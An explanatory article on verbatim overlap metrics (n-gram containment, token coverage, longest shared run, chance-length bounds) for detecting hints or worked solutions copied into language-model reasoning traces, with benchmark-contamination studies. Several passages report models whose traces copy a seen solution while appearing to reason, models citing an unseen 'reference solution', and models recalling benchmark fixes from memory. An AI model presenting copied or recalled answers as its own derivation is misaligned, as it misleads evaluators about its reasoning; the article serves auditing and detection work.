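# Verbatim overlap metrics for finding reference text reproduced in model reasoning traces

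## How does reference text get into a reasoning trace, and what is compared with what?

Verbatim overlap metrics measure how much of one text appears unchanged in another. Their older uses include catching plagiarism and finding test questions in training data. A newer use is finding copied text in reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Developers often collect traces from one model to train another. Sometimes the first model could see a hint or a worked solution while it wrote, and some of its traces repeat that text instead of working anything out. Checking the final answer won't reveal the copying, because a copied solution also ends in the right answer.

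The text that an auditor looks for inside a trace is the reference text. It may be a hint, a worked solution or a fix for a bug. A small problem will serve as the running example: how many positive integers n up to 100 make n² + n divisible by 6? The answer is 66. Suppose the reference text is the following two-sentence solution, in LaTeX, the usual markup for mathematics:

```
Since $n^2+n=n(n+1)$ is a product of two consecutive integers, it is always even, so it is divisible by $6$ exactly when $3$ divides $n$ or $n+1$. Each case gives $33$ values of $n$ up to $100$, so the answer is $33+33=66$.
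```

Before comparing two texts, a program splits both into tokens. A token can be a word, a character, or a word piece from a language model's vocabulary. Overlap figures depend on this choice, so they mean little unless the reader knows which unit was used. An n-gram is n consecutive tokens. With words as tokens, the phrase "product of two consecutive integers" has five tokens and three 3-grams: "product of two", "of two consecutive" and "two consecutive integers". With characters as tokens, the same phrase has 35 tokens and 33 3-grams. A text of L tokens has L − n + 1 n-grams. A shared run is an unbroken sequence of tokens that occurs in both the trace and the reference text, and a single changed token ends it.

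### The generator sees the solution

The usual way to build a set of training traces is to ask a model each question several times and keep the attempts that reach the correct answer. Hard problems need many attempts, because a model that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, or fifty attempts for a problem it solves one time in fifty. *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that takes less compute, which is to give the model the answer along with the question and ask for reasoning that leads to it.

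*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the self-taught reasoner, a 2022 method that gave a model the answer as a hint on problems it had failed. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, which is to generate successful attempts with the extra information visible and then fine-tune on them. In that paper, the extra information came from the recorded actions of a stronger model. In one version it was a list of function calls with their arguments, so the reference text need not be prose.

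The amount of reference text a generator can copy depends on its prompt. A generator that saw a full worked solution can reuse whole sentences, which overlap metrics can detect. If the prompt gave only the final answer, such as "66", the generator can copy only that, and no string comparison can distinguish a copied 66 from a derived one. Other signs may still show that the generator saw the answer. Tang and colleagues told their teacher models to conceal the answer they had received, but the resulting traces still mentioned an expected answer, and some mentioned the instruction to conceal it.

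Reference text can also enter a trace indirectly, even when the model that writes most of the trace never sees the solution. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) had one model, the writer, reason in chunks while a second model, the tutor, compared its work with a human-written solution. When the writer stalled, the tutor cut the trace back to its last useful paragraph and inserted a hint. Hints came in five strengths, from a line naming the next goal to a full working of the step on which the writer was stuck. The tutor then reworded each hint to read like the writer's own reasoning. Of the 2,130 traces that passed the final check, 1,362 contain at least one such hint.

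Comparing the trace with the human solution may therefore be the wrong check for an auditor. The text is rewritten twice between the two, so the solution's wording may be gone even where its idea remains. The inserted hint is a much better reference text. Mahdavi and colleagues stored it with each trace, but many pipelines don't.

### Only the teacher sees the solution

A model can also mention a solution that was never in its prompt after on-policy self-distillation, a training method that *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced. In this method, the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given only the problem, while the teacher is also given a reference solution and told to solve the problem in its own way after understanding that solution.

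The student writes an attempt. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for what the next token should be. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For a problem x, a reference solution y\* and a student attempt ŷ, the loss is

$$
\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big),
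$$

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, ŷ_{<n} is the part of the attempt before position n, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, work out the scale. An attempt of at most 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000 give two tables of roughly 1,024 by 150,000 probabilities. Wherever the teacher rates a token as likelier than the student does, the update pushes the student's probability for it up.

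So the solution influences the student without appearing in the text that the student trains on. *Leaky Students* (2026) also notes that the reference answer acts through the teacher's probabilities, and that the training does not directly reward the student for reproducing that answer.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin et al., 2026) shows an example in which a model trained this way still refers to a reference solution, though there was none in its prompt. The model works out an answer, writes that "the reference solution says" something different, and starts to re-examine its work. Such remarks became steadily more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy on held-out data peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

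Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. The loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t}).
$$

The first part, which the student can reduce, is the distance between the student and the teacher's average behaviour over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. The second is the mutual information between the next token and the particular solution R, which measures how much the teacher's choice of token depends on having read R. The student never sees R, so it cannot reduce this part. Averaged over solutions, the second part contributes nothing to the gradient, but each example's gradient still moves the student towards that example's solution, and these updates need not cancel over a training run. Once the student has learned what it can from the first part, they dominate, and the student starts to store links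 between problems and their solutions in its weights.

That argument shows how the content of a solution could get into the model, but the student's use of the phrase "reference solution" is weaker evidence that it did. The teacher's prompt contains that phrase in the example Zhao, Xie and colleagues give, so the student may have learned only the wording. Rates in *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) are at least partly consistent with this explanation. The trained student referred to an unavailable solution, answer key, hint or piece of guidance in 3.0% of its outputs on training problems and in 2.2% on held-out problems, for which training had supplied no solution to remember. When the teacher saw a structured outline instead of the complete solution, the rates fell to 0.5% and 0.4%.

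For a training problem, an auditor of such a model can therefore reasonably use the solution that the teacher saw as the reference text. A new problem may have no reference text, so the auditor would have to rely on remarks about a hint, without any overlap to support them.

### The model remembers the solution

Published problems and their solutions end up in training data, and a model may recall them with no hint in the prompt and no teacher. Robert and Qader cite findings that some models can complete from memory half of the problem statements in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

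A well-documented case in programming comes from OpenAI's audit *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a real bug report with the fix that the project's developers wrote. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its change works.

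In one task from Django, a web framework, the hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning trace and guessed that it had been added around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model knew the Django release notes, which were not in the task. The trace does not quote the notes, so a string comparison between the two would probably find little beyond the parameter's name.

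The other finding is about exact wording, and it does not come from reasoning traces. OpenAI showed that GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could reproduce reference fixes or task text when prompted. It chose these models to exclude reasoning models. GPT-5.2-Chat gave the two added lines of a Django fix word for word, but put them a few lines too early in the function. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another project's fix and the lines beneath it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave a changed regular expression and the line numbers of the change. These replies show that the models had stored the text. The audit did not measure how often such text appears unprompted in a trace.

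Recall is also more work to audit, because the prompt doesn't contain the reference text. The auditor has to guess which published solution might have been in the model's training data, and find a copy.

### Why the comparison runs one way

Once an auditor has both texts, the obvious question is how similar they are. For copying in traces, that is usually the wrong question. Let G(R) be the set of distinct n-grams in the reference text and G(T) the set in the trace. A common symmetric score, the Jaccard similarity, divides what the two sets share by everything in either of them. Containment divides the same shared part by the reference text alone:

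$$
J = \frac{|G(R)\cap G(T)|}{|G(R)\cup G(T)|}, \qquad C = \frac{|G(R)\cap G(T)|}{|G(R)|}.
$$

Swapping R and T changes C but not J. This matters because traces are much longer than solutions. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,319 mathematics problems with several versions of each solution. The polished solutions average 526 tokens (word pieces from the Qwen3 models' vocabulary), and the full traces average 4,916.

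A trace of that length that contains the entire polished solution has a containment of 1. If few n-grams repeat, so that token counts can stand in for n-gram counts, its Jaccard similarity is about 526/4,916, or 0.11, low enough to make the two documents look barely related. If the model continues to 20,000 tokens, the similarity drops to 0.03, though the trace contains just as much of the solution. A 1,000-token trace that copies only a quarter of the solution scores 0.09, so it ranks well above the 20,000-token trace that copies all of it.

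Containment ignores the length of the trace, and a longer trace has more chances to contain the same formula through independent derivation, meaning the model solved the problem without the reference text. It also doesn't measure how much of the trace is copied. Dividing by G(T) instead gives that share, which is about 11% in the first example. A low containment score doesn't rule out copying when the reference text is long. For example, Yang and colleagues gave their self-distillation teacher complete reasoning traces from a larger model, and a trace could copy a full paragraph from a reference text of that length and still have low containment.

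### Four traces for one problem

Here is one line from each of four invented traces for the running example. In the first, second and fourth traces, the model could see the two-sentence solution. The third is a blind trace, meaning the model did not see the solution.

| How the line arose | The line |
|---|---|
| Copied | `Let me think. Since $n^2+n=n(n+1)$ is a product of two consecutive integers, it is always even, so it is divisible by $6$ exactly when $3$ divides $n$ or $n+1$.` |
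| Copied with small edits | `Since $n^2 + n = n(n+1)$ is the product of two consecutive integers, it's always even, so it is divisible by 6 precisely when $3$ divides $n$ or $n+1$.` |
| Independently derived | `Try factoring: $n^2+n=n(n+1)$ and one of $n$, $n+1$ is even, so I need $n \equiv 0$ or $2 \pmod 3$.` |
| Paraphrased | `Neighbouring whole numbers always multiply to something even, which leaves only the question of whether three goes into either of them.` |

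Here a word is anything between two spaces, with punctuation and markup left as they are. The copied line shares a run of 26 words with the reference text, which is the whole first sentence. In the edited line, five trivial changes cut the longest shared run to seven words, "always even, so it is divisible by". The longest shared run in the independent line is two words, "even, so". That line also contains the factorisation exactly as it appears in the reference text, which counts as one word here but as 14 consecutive characters if characters are the tokens. The paraphrase never matches more than one word at a time, so it ranks below the independent line by shared wording, although the paraphrase's author had read the solution and the independent line's author had not.

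## How is overlap counted with n-grams, and how long should an n-gram be?

In the running example, five small edits cut the longest shared run from 26 words to seven, although the trace repeats nearly the whole sentence. Such edits affect n-gram metrics less, because these metrics add up every shared piece. The size of the difference depends on the formula, n and the choice of token.

### Containment and token coverage

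Containment (C_n for a given n) measures how many of the reference text's n-grams also occur in the trace. Token coverage (K_n) counts tokens instead. It is the share of the reference text's tokens that lie inside at least one shared n-gram. For a reference text R of L tokens and a trace T with the set of n-grams G_n(T), the formula is

$$
K_n=\frac{\text{number of tokens of } R \text{ inside an } n\text{-gram that is also in } G_n(T)}{L}.
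$$

Suppose a trace copies a 60-word passage but changes every tenth word. That leaves six runs of nine words. Each run contains two 8-grams, so 12 of the passage's 53 8-grams survive, and containment at n = 8 is 23%. Those twelve 8-grams include all 54 unchanged words, so token coverage is 90%. Here is the same passage at other values of n:

| n | Surviving n-grams | Containment | Token coverage |
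|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 of 57 | 63% | 90% |
| 8 | 12 of 53 | 23% | 90% |
| 9 | 6 of 52 | 12% | 90% |
| 10 | 0 of 51 | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 0 of 48 | 0% | 0% |

Containment falls steadily as n grows. Token coverage stays at 90% until n exceeds the length of the runs, then drops to zero.

The two differ because a run of m tokens contains only m − n + 1 n-grams, so every separate run costs n − 1 of them. Suppose there are k shared runs, each at least n tokens long, with M tokens between them. If no n-gram repeats, then

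$$
C_n=\frac{M-k(n-1)}{L-n+1},\qquad K_n=\frac{M}{L}.
$$

Splitting the same amount of copied text into more runs lowers containment but doesn't change token coverage, so the two metrics can rank traces in opposite orders. A trace that copies only 28 consecutive words of the passage has a containment of 40% at n = 8, compared with 23% for the edited copy. But its token coverage is 47%, about half that of the edited copy.

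Published rules differ for the same reason. The developers of PaLM, a Google language model, checked for benchmark contamination, meaning test questions or answers that appear in training data. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that they counted a test question as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that also uses 8-grams but flags a text when more than 50% of its tokens match. The newer filter would flag the edited 60-word passage, but PaLM's rule would not.

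Jiang and colleagues used both kinds of rule to search documents from the Pile, a public training corpus, for text from the reading benchmark SQuAD. A document counted as contaminated if any of its sentences did. A containment rule that required half of a sentence's 4-grams to match flagged 0.08% of documents. A coverage rule that required 70% of the tokens to match, at n = 6, flagged 76%. The formulas probably explain only part of that gap, since every shared 6-gram contains three shared 4-grams.

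Token coverage reflects the extent of copying better than containment does when a copied passage has edits scattered through it, but it also counts stock phrases heavily. Five unrelated 8-word phrases spread over a 60-word solution produce a token coverage of 67% and a containment of 9%. High coverage with low containment therefore means many short runs, and someone has to read them to see whether they come from an edited copy or from standard wording.

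### What one edit destroys

A token in the middle of a text belongs to n n-grams, so changing or deleting it breaks all n of them. Inserting a token breaks the n − 1 n-grams that span the gap. Changing one token therefore breaks four 4-grams or thirteen 13-grams (fewer near the ends of the text).

Evenly spaced edits, as in the 60-word passage, break more long n-grams than random edits do. If each word instead has an independent 10% chance of changing, an n-gram remains intact with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 66% for a 4-gram, 43% for an 8-gram and 25% for a 13-gram. Random edits leave some long stretches unchanged, so a few 13-grams usually remain intact.

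Short n-grams can still match after the text is edited, but they also match ordinary phrases. The running example's solution contains the 4-gram "so the answer is". A blind trace could easily end with those words, which alone would give it a token coverage of 10% at n = 4. The solution's phrase "is divisible by $6$" is nearly as likely to appear, because the problem asks about divisibility by 6.

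A small change in n can greatly change how many documents are flagged. Jiang and colleagues searched for text from a benchmark of news articles by flagging any document that shared an n-gram with the benchmark. They flagged 3.48% of documents at n = 9, 1.32% at n = 10 and 0.54% at n = 11. They also point out that the length of the reference text limits n. Many sentences in SST-2, a benchmark of film-review snippets, have fewer than eight words, so they contain no 8-gram. An auditor faces the same problem when the reference text is a one-line hint.

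One response is to tie n to the length of the text. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a suite of models for studying memorisation, did this to count accurately how often certain texts occurred in the models' training data. For texts of more than 40 tokens, it searched for pieces half as long as the text, starting a new piece every quarter of the text's length. This method always detects a shared run of at least three quarters of the text and never detects one shorter than half. It works for finding whole duplicates, but it would miss a trace that copies one step of a long worked solution.

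Another response is to keep n short and give less weight to n-grams that appear in many other solutions. A common phrase like "so the answer is" would then add almost nothing to the score, while an unusual choice of words would still count. The quality of the weights depends on the collection of solutions used to calculate them, which should cover similar problems.

### The same n in words, characters and model tokens

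Many contamination filters use n = 13, following GPT-3, but the unit they count varies. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) counts words after stripping punctuation. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) counts an English word as 1 and a Chinese character as 0.5, so its 13-gram is 13 English words or 26 Chinese characters. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes a large set of reasoning traces built for training, counts tokens from a Qwen2 model's vocabulary.

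*MixtureVitae* (2025) also uses 13-grams of words, but first removes common English words such as "the" and "of", so each n-gram covers a longer stretch of the original text. If a program dropped "since", "is", "a", "of", "it", "so", "by", "when" and "or" from the first sentence of the running example, the first 13 remaining words would span 23 words of the original. The resulting n-gram would also still match text that had "the product" in place of "a product".

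LaTeX widens these differences. The factorisation `$n^2+n=n(n+1)$` is one word and 14 characters, and a model's vocabulary typically splits it into about ten tokens. The solution's first 13 words contain 81 characters. Thirteen characters are too few to cover the factorisation, while 13 model tokens, counted from the dollar sign, end at roughly the word "product".

So an n that requires a long stretch of matching prose may require only one matching formula. The sum of the first n squares, `\frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}`, is a single word but around 13 model tokens. Two people who solve a problem separately and both write it could share a 13-gram of model tokens without sharing any prose. Counting in words can instead miss copied text when the spacing changes. Adding spaces turns the factorisation in the running example from one word into five, and every n-gram that contained the original word stops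 matching.

The table below compares the four invented lines with the complete two-sentence solution, which has 41 words and 223 characters. As before, words keep their punctuation and markup. Each cell gives the number of shared n-grams and the containment.

| Line | 4 words (38 in solution) | 8 words (34) | 13 words (29) | 13 characters (211) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 23 (61%) | 19 (56%) | 14 (48%) | 134 (64%) |
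| Copied with small edits | 9 (24%) | 0 | 0 | 74 (35%) |
| Independently derived | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (2%) |
| Paraphrased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The copied line can't reach 100% because it contains only the first of the solution's two sentences. With 8-word and 13-word n-grams, the edited line scores the same as the independent one. With 4-word n-grams, its 24% containment and 44% token coverage reveal the copying.

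Character 13-grams also distinguish the edited line from the independent one, but the independent line no longer scores zero. It has four matches, all from the factorisation and the spaces around it. A rule that flags any shared 13-gram would therefore wrongly flag the independent line if it counted characters, and miss the edited line if it counted words. No combination of n and unit in the table detects the paraphrase.

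### The ConTAM study

The most thorough test of n-gram length comes from research on benchmark contamination. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) used their Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM) to compare four metrics on 13 benchmarks. They tested four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models, and searched the training data of each family. A test question in their study corresponds to the reference text, and the entire training corpus to the trace.

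Nobody knew which test questions were really contaminated, so the researchers used the estimated performance gain in place of correct labels. This is the model's score on the full benchmark minus its score on the questions that a metric does not flag. If a model answers 60% of all questions correctly but only 55% of the unflagged ones, the estimated gain is 5 points. A good metric should flag the questions on which the model has an unfair advantage.

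Each metric gives every question a score between 0 and 1, so the researchers also had to choose a threshold above which a question counts as contaminated. They chose it separately for each model and benchmark, by maximising

$$
z=\frac{\text{estimated performance gain}}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}},
$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the benchmark and N is the number of unflagged questions. Dividing by the standard error stops a handful of lucky questions from deciding the threshold. The researchers also plotted the gain against the share of the benchmark flagged, to see whether a metric put the useful matches ahead of the useless ones.

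All four metrics count model tokens. The table shows how often each one detected a significant gain at n = 8 across 91 model-benchmark pairs.

| Metric in the study | What it measures | Pairs with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| NGRAM-MATCH | Containment | 37 |
| TOKEN-MATCH | Token coverage | 36 |
| TOKEN-EXTEND | Token coverage, with an option to allow some substituted tokens | 33 |
| LONGEST-MATCH | Length of the longest match as a share of the question, with the same option | 54 |

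The longest match did best. It was the only metric to find a significant gain on GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks), though only for Llama models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it found a gain for all seven models, while the other metrics found gains for only two or three.

Singh and colleagues give a plausible reason. Containment and token coverage add up fragments that may come from unrelated documents. Word problems are full of stock fragments such as "to make every square inch of the", so a question containing several of them can score highly even if the question itself appears in no document in the corpus. Counting only the longest match avoids this.

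On HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense, the metrics that add up fragments usually ordered the questions better than it did. In both benchmarks, the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, so the researchers suspect that even an unrelated fragment of the right answer could help. On three other benchmarks, no metric found a significant gain for any model, though the metrics could flag up to about half of the questions on two of those benchmarks.

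The researchers tried n-gram lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20, and values above 8 missed contamination on almost every benchmark. On PIQA, 67.9% of questions had at least one match in Llama 1's training data at n = 8, but only 33.8% did at n = 10. Missing these questions lowered the estimated gain from contamination. For the largest Llama model, it reached only about 4 points at n = 10 and above, and was higher at n = 8. The researchers didn't test values below 8, so we don't know whether 5 or 6 would have worked better.

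Allowing substitutions barely changed the order of the questions. The researchers let a match skip over up to five differing tokens and compared the resulting order with the order without skips. The rank correlations were between 0.978 and 0.997, where 1 means an identical order. Individual scores did change, in one case by 0.54, but the same questions generally stayed near the top. Skips only cover one token replaced by another, so an inserted or deleted word still ends the match. The researchers suspect that this is why skips helped so little.

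They also tried ignoring n-grams that occurred only a few times in the training data. This too missed contamination, so a single occurrence can matter.

The best thresholds were low. For the longest match they ranged from 0.05 to 0.23, and on GSM8K they were around 0.11, or roughly a tenth of the question. One GSM8K problem about toy wheels matched the training data only on "cars and 73 motorcycles", for a score of 0.115. The two larger Llama models solved it and the two smaller ones didn't. Singh and colleagues think the match is probably real contamination, but one question isn't enough to prove it. Thresholds varied much more between benchmarks than between models on the same benchmark, so a cutoff tuned on one kind of text may not suit another.

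The largest Llama model gained 18 points from contamination on HumanEval, a coding test, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same contamination on around half of the benchmarks, but less on some easier ones, perhaps because they already did well without it.

### What carries over to reasoning traces

The study's criterion for judging metrics is the hardest part to apply to reasoning traces. Singh and colleagues treat a match as a false positive if contamination doesn't raise the model's score, but an auditor of reasoning traces would still want to find it. A trace that copies a worked solution is poor training data even if the model could have solved the problem alone. The criterion also relies only on correlation, so a metric could look good because it flags easy questions, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

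Singh and colleagues give the example of a training corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, which is nearly 300 million times as long as the average trace in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics data (4,916 tokens). A phrase has far more chances to appear by accident in such a corpus than in one trace, which suggests that an auditor can use a shorter n for traces. But the trace and the solution concern the same problem and share its names, numbers and formulas, so accidental matches are more common than the difference in length implies.

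The longest match may also have less of an advantage. It did well in the study partly because it ignored fragments from unrelated documents. When one trace is compared with one solution, all the fragments come from the same two texts, and several medium-length runs in the right order are good evidence of an edited copy. Using only the longest run would discard that evidence.

The study also used old models, Llama 1 and Pythia from 2023, and tested them without later training in following instructions or reasoning. Their gains from an 8-token match are weak evidence of how a current model uses a hint in its prompt. The effect of edits on n-grams doesn't depend on the model, so that part of the case against a large n still holds.

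### Newer tests of n

OpenThoughts tested its filter on 3,092 contaminated questions and 3,000 clean ones written from scratch. The contaminated questions were altered versions of questions from three benchmarks, with surrounding text added, synonyms and new variable names swapped in, or the formatting changed. The filter flags a question if it shares any 13-gram of model tokens with a test question, or if the two are at least 75% similar by longest common subsequence, which allows gaps. It missed 12 of the contaminated questions and wrongly removed 1.4% of the clean ones. Shortening the n-grams significantly increased the number of wrong removals.

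This may not count against a short n in general, because the rule is unusually strict and one shared n-gram is enough to flag a question as contaminated. A rule that requires a certain share of n-grams to match can allow for a few accidental matches. The published results also don't show how many contaminated questions the 13-grams caught without the other comparison.

Contamination was much harder to detect in real data. In *What Should We Remove?*, Xin (2026) examined 16 public collections of mathematics problems for overlap with six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs, each with one training problem and one test problem, without seeing similarity scores. One rule flagged a pair if the problems were identical or nearly so, if 13-gram coverage was at least 50%, or if estimated Jaccard similarity was at least 0.7. On collections and test questions held out for the final check, 70%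 of the pairs it flagged were contaminated, and it found 30% of the contaminated pairs. On the rest of the data, the figures were 18% and 26%.

Xin's results probably differ from those of OpenThoughts for several reasons. The artificial edits in OpenThoughts may have left long runs of text intact, and its rule required only one match, while Xin's required half of the text to match. Xin's reviewers also counted reworded versions of a problem as contaminated, and many of those may share no 13-gram with the original. Xin didn't vary n, so the audit shows that a 13-gram rule can miss most contamination in mathematics, but not which n would have missed less.

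The recent test closest to an auditor's task compares one passage with one document. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built at Bloomberg that copies passages from company documents before it answers a question. A filter checks that each passage occurs in its source. It divides the number of n-grams the passage shares with the document by the total number in the passage, so it measures how much of the model's text comes from the document. For a trace, the equivalent is the share of the trace that matches the solution.

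Kabra and colleagues tried n = 3, 5 and 7 with three thresholds. With a threshold of 70%, the results were:

| n | Passages kept | Partly unsupported text left after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 91% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 78% | 0.4% |

Kabra and colleagues chose n = 5. Going from 3 to 5 removed most of the remaining unsupported text and discarded almost no passages, while going from 5 to 7 discarded many more passages for little benefit. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they identified unsupported text with the same n-gram overlap that they were tuning, and they didn't use human labels to decide which n was right.

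Their other measurements suggest using more than one n. When the larger of their two models answered directly from the documents, 89% of the words in its answers also occurred in the source. The overlap fell to 64% for 2-grams, 44% for 5-grams and 32% for 10-grams. With the copying pipeline, it fell only from 99.9% for single words to 97.9% for 10-grams. Overlap from exact copying stays high as n grows, while overlap from shared vocabulary drops quickly. It can also drop quickly when a copy has been edited, as it does for the 60-word passage between n = 9 and n = 10, so a steep fall doesn't rule out copying in a trace.

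For comparing one solution with one trace, 5-grams of words are a reasonable place to start. They are short enough that some will still match when the copied text has scattered edits, and both texts are small enough that trying 3, 8 and 13 as well takes almost no extra time. If the solution is mostly formulas, a 5-gram of words can span several equations, so n-grams of characters or model tokens, with a larger n, will detect copying that word n-grams don't.

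## What does the longest shared passage show?

Computer scientists call the longest shared run the longest common substring, because a substring is any unbroken stretch of a text. An auditor can print this run and judge it by eye, which is an advantage over containment and token coverage. It also found contamination more often than the other metrics in Singh and colleagues' comparison.

The longest common subsequence is the longest list of tokens that both texts contain in the same order. Unlike the longest shared passage, it allows any number of other tokens in between. ROUGE-L, a score for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones, uses this measure. Its recall version divides the length of the subsequence by the length of the reference text.

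Here are both measures for the four invented lines, with words as tokens and percentages of the solution's 41 words:

| Line | Longest common substring | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 26 (63%) | 26 (63%) |
| Copied with small edits | 7 (17%) | 20 (49%) |
| Independently derived | 2 (5%) | 6 (15%) |
| Paraphrased | 1 (2%) | 3 (7%) |

The subsequence skips the edits in the second line and matches nearly three times as many words as the substring. But these lines have at most 29 words, and real traces often have thousands.

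Because gaps are allowed, a long trace can score high without copying anything. The solution contains the words "is, a, of, two, it, is, so, it, is, by, when, or, of, up, to, so, the, is" in that order, as well as the symbol `$n$` twice. A blind trace of several thousand words could easily contain all 20 in the right order, spread across many paragraphs. It would then score at least 49%, as much as the edited copy.

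*On the Variance of the Length of the Longest Common Subsequences* (2018) considers random text whose tokens are drawn from a set of k equally likely ones. Such a text needs to be only about k times as long as the reference text to contain all of it as a subsequence. With k = 20, about 820 random tokens would be enough to give a 41-token solution a score of 100%, even though the longest shared run would be only about three tokens.

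ROUGE-L is often reported as an F-score, which also depends on the length of the trace and so, like Jaccard similarity, is low for any long trace. A 5,000-word trace that contains the entire solution would score only 1.6%.

### Finding the longest run

The standard method fills a table with one row per token of the reference text and one column per token of the trace. Each cell holds the length of the shared run that ends at those two tokens. If the tokens differ, the cell is 0. If they match, it is one more than the cell diagonally up and to the left, or 1 if there is no such cell.

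Take "so it is even" as the reference text and "it is odd so it is" as the trace:

| | it | is | odd | so | it | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **so** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **it** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **is** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **even** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, "so" matches once and starts a run. In the second row, "it" matches twice. The first match starts a new run, giving a cell of 1, and the second continues the run that began with "so", giving 2. In the third row, "is" extends both runs, to 2 and 3. The largest number in the table is 3, so the longest run is the three words ending at that column, "so it is".

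For texts of m and n tokens, this takes m × n steps. Comparing a 500-token solution with a 20,000-token trace takes 10 million steps. Memory use stays low because each row depends only on the row above it. At the average lengths in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics data, comparing each of the 5,319 solutions with one trace would take roughly 14 billion steps.

A suffix array avoids most of that work. A suffix is everything from some position to the end of the text, and a suffix array lists the suffixes in alphabetical order. The program joins the two texts with a separator, sorts all the suffixes and compares each one with the next. In the example, "so it is" (from the trace) comes directly before "so it is even" (from the reference text), and they share three words. Any suffixes listed between two that begin with the same words must also begin with those words, so the longest shared run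 always appears in a pair of neighbours from different texts. Programs can build the array and measure the overlap between neighbours in time proportional to m + n.

A suffix automaton can also find the longest shared run in linear time. It is a network of states that represents every run in the reference text, and a text of L tokens needs fewer than 2L states. The program reads the trace one token at a time and tracks the longest run ending at the current token that also appears in the reference. When the next token doesn't extend the match, the program drops tokens from the start of the run until it does. This suits an auditor who has many traces for one problem, because the program builds the automaton once and reuses it for every trace.

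### How long a run can arise by chance

Two unrelated texts will share some run, so the question is how long a run needs to be before it means anything. Arratia and Waterman (1985), in *An Erdős-Rényi Law with Shifts*, answered this for random sequences, with DNA in mind. Suppose that any token of one text matches any token of the other with probability p. A run of ℓ tokens starting at a given pair of positions then matches with probability p^ℓ, and there are about mn pairs of positions. The expected number of such matches is mn·p^ℓ, which falls to 1 when

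$$
\ell = \frac{\log(mn)}{\log(1/p)}.
$$

For m = 500, n = 20,000 and p = 0.05, this gives 5.4 tokens. A more exact formula from Arratia, Gordon and Waterman's *An Extreme Value Theory for Sequence Matching* gives an expected length of 5.1. By the same count, the probability of a run of at least 8 tokens is below 1 in 2,500, and the probability of at least 10 tokens is about 1 in a million.

p depends on the choice of token. It is the sum of the squared frequencies of all the tokens, so common tokens contribute most to it. For words in ordinary English prose, p is nearer 0.01 than 0.05, which would lower the chance length to about 3.5 words.

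Text length has little effect in this formula. Doubling both texts adds less than half a token to the longest run at p = 0.05. By contrast, for the longest common subsequence of two random texts of n tokens each, *Expected length of the longest common subsequence for large alphabets* gives a length of about 2n√p when p is small, so doubling both texts doubles it.

The longest passage shared by real solutions to the same problem exceeds the chance length for several reasons. One is that words depend on their neighbours. For example, most writers follow "so the answer" with "is". Barros, Liao and Rousseau (2018) extended the law to such sequences in *On the shortest distance between orbits and the longest common substring problem*. In their version, the Rényi entropy replaces log(1/p). It measures how quickly two independent passages become less likely to match as they get longer. If each further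 token matched with a probability of 30% instead of 5%, the chance length for the same two texts would rise from about 5 tokens to 13.

Even that version assumes that the two texts are independent, but a trace and a solution for the same problem share names, numbers and formulas, and both may quote the question. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) tested reasoning models on GSM-Infinite, a set of mathematics problems with adjustable context length, and found that 52.7% of the 10-grams in Qwen3.5-9B's traces also occurred in the prompt at 64,000 tokens of context. If a worked solution begins by restating the problem, a blind trace could share that whole restatement.

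An auditor can ignore any run that also appears in the problem statement. MOSS, a plagiarism checker for student programs, can similarly ignore starter code that a teacher gives to the whole class. Lists can also produce long shared runs without copying, since two people who both write out the numbers from 1 to 20 will share a run of 20 words.

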